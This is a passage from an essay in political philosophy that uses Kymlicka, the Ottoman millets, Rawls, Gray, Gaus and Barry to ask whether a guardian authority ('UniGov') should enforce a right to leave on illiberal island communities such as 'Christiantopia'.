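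### Peace without freedom to dissent

Rawls traced liberal toleration to Europe's wars of religion, in which Catholics and Protestants eventually learned to live together. He assumed the lesson was to let each person follow his own conscience. The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka points out that the Ottoman Empire kept the peace in another way. As *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights*, a reply to Kymlicka, summarises the case, the empire's Muslim rulers let the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews run their own religious life, and these communities did not tolerate dissent among their members.

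The empire called each of these communities a *millet*. Walzer notes that everyone had to belong to one, and that the minority millets had legal control over their members, who had no rights of conscience or association against the millet. The system allowed some variation. In the sixteenth century the Karaites, a Jewish sect, gained fiscal independence without becoming a full millet, and a Protestant millet that the empire recognised much later chose to govern itself more liberally. Kymlicka described the arrangement as a federation of theocracies, a description that would also fit an archipelago with an army but no embassies.

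The Ottoman millet system was unequal. Reinkowski's *Ottoman Multiculturalism* describes the older contract behind it, under which Jews and Christians were protected and could practise their religion if they recognised Islamic sovereignty. The Muslim millet ranked first, followed by the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews. A Christian could leave his community by becoming a Muslim, but a Muslim who left Islam risked death. In 1843 the authorities beheaded a young Armenian who had converted to Islam and then returned to Christianity. European ambassadors protested, and the following year the government promised to end such executions. Some historians doubt that the early empire had anything as orderly as a millet system.

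With those qualifications, Ottoman communities with different religions lived in peace for long periods under the millets, without any general right for individuals to switch communities. This is strong evidence against one defence of the exit right that a political liberal might give, that such communities can't live in peace without it. Yaqeen Institute's *Tolerance, Minorities, and Ideological Perspectives* goes further and argues that putting the community's rights before the individual's was arguably the more effective form of pluralism. Christiantopia's elders would surely prefer it. If UniGov asked only each island's leaders what terms they wanted, most leaders of illiberal islands might well choose millets.

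Kymlicka argues that if two kinds of toleration can both keep the peace, liberals who insist on individual freedom of conscience need another reason for it, which he thinks must be the value of autonomy. This would be a serious problem for Rawls, who tried to avoid resting his case on autonomy. Kymlicka is right that peace alone isn't a sufficient reason, but Anabaptists give another one that doesn't depend on autonomy. They would let a person leave because they believe a forced member isn't a member, whatever they think of self-examination. Kymlicka could answer that this protects only her freedom to leave. It gives her no right to stay in the church and preach against its doctrines, and his argument from autonomy is much harder to avoid when defending that freedom. A guardian that enforces exit and leaves doctrine alone doesn't have to provide it.

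### What a guardian can say to those who still refuse

Some elders will have heard all the religious arguments and rejected them. Political philosophers have proposed several ways for a guardian to deal with such elders, each with different trade-offs.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argues that liberal countries should treat some peoples that are not liberal, which he calls "decent", as equals. He imagines one called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high political office but other religions flourish. A decent people doesn't attack its neighbours, consults the groups within it before making laws, and protects certain human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Because that liberty may be unequal, Rawls says such a country must let people emigrate and help them do so, which is more than Kukathas would require of any society.

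Rawls doesn't require equality inside the community, and the elders could keep an established church. His proposal would suit a guardian well if the islands were like Kazanistan. But Kazanistan is an imaginary country, and it accepts the right to emigrate because Rawls designed it to. A real theocracy that refuses this right isn't decent by his definition. He tells liberals how to regard such a theocracy but gives it little reason to change. He says the human rights on his list aren't peculiarly liberal, which is plausible for freedom from slavery but less so for helping apostates to leave.

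John Gray, a British political philosopher, thinks liberals should stop looking for principles everyone can accept. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he recommends a *modus vivendi*, a set of terms that lets different ways of life coexist because nearly all of them have some interest in peace. He thinks there are many good ways to live and no single ranking of them. Communities don't need a shared idea of justice to agree on terms, and the terms can differ from place to place. Gray still holds every regime to some minimum standards, because he thinks evils such as genocide and torture make any worthwhile life impossible.

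UniGov could follow Gray by bargaining. It might offer to cancel its class for children under thirteen if Christiantopia lets adults leave freely, and the elders might accept because they want protection from invaders, without agreeing with any liberal theory. But the daughter takes no part in the bargaining. If the elders' position is strong enough, they can hold out for a treaty without an exit right, as the heads of the millets in effect had. Gray's minimum would stop them from torturing her but would not clearly stop them from keeping her from leaving. The terms may also change whenever one side becomes stronger, which is partly why Rawls rejected this kind of agreement as a basis for justice.

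Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher, wanted a firmer basis for agreement than a bargain. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he argues that a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has enough reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Their reasons don't have to match. An atheist may support an exit right because she values autonomy, an Anabaptist because he believes forced membership is worthless, and a missionary because he wants converts from other communities. Most of the arguments in this section could contribute to such a *convergence*, without anyone having to restate his religious reasons in terms the others share.

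But this approach gives everyone something close to a veto. The right to leave might survive if the only groups were Anabaptists and missionaries, but UniGov's class almost certainly would not, because many parents would rather have no rule than that one. A jurist who sincerely believes that an apostate must go to prison has reason to reject even the right to leave.

Gaus can answer the jurist, since the daughter has a veto too. The elders' rule that she must stay needs a justification she could accept by her own standards, and it has none. When neither side's rule has authority, Gaus puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to use force, so she may leave. This result depends on seeking agreement from each person individually. If UniGov sought convergence among islands or families, as the Ottomans dealt with millets, the parents' veto would count and hers would not. Gaus therefore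 needs the same starting point as Bader, and an elder who rejected it in Bader's argument will also reject it in Gaus's.

Brian Barry would stop trying to win the elder over. In "How Not to Defend Liberal Institutions" (1990), he argued that people who are certain of their creed and willing to impose it have no good reason, given their beliefs, to accept liberal institutions. He thought liberals should admit this and promote a liberal outlook openly. In *Culture and Equality*, he denied that a liberal society has to accommodate every culture to be fair. If a group's customs require it to treat some members unjustly, he thought, the group has no complaint when the law stops it. Raz is just as open about the values behind his defence of autonomy.

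A guardian that followed Barry would give up the hope that everyone could accept its rules, but it could be honest with the elders. It would tell them that they are wrong to hold the daughter, and that it will stop them even though it knows they disagree. Sandel's complaint that liberals who claim neutrality argue in bad faith would not apply to this answer. The elders might even respect it more than a proof that they had secretly agreed all along.

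However, being honest about its values doesn't settle how far the guardian should go in imposing them. Barry's values require much more than a right to leave, and he severely criticized the ruling that let Amish teenagers leave school early. A guardian could be as frank as Barry and still enforce only a short list of guarantees, but it would need a separate reason to keep the list short. Canada's residential schools provide one, since the officials who ran them were also quite open about what they thought was best for other people's children.
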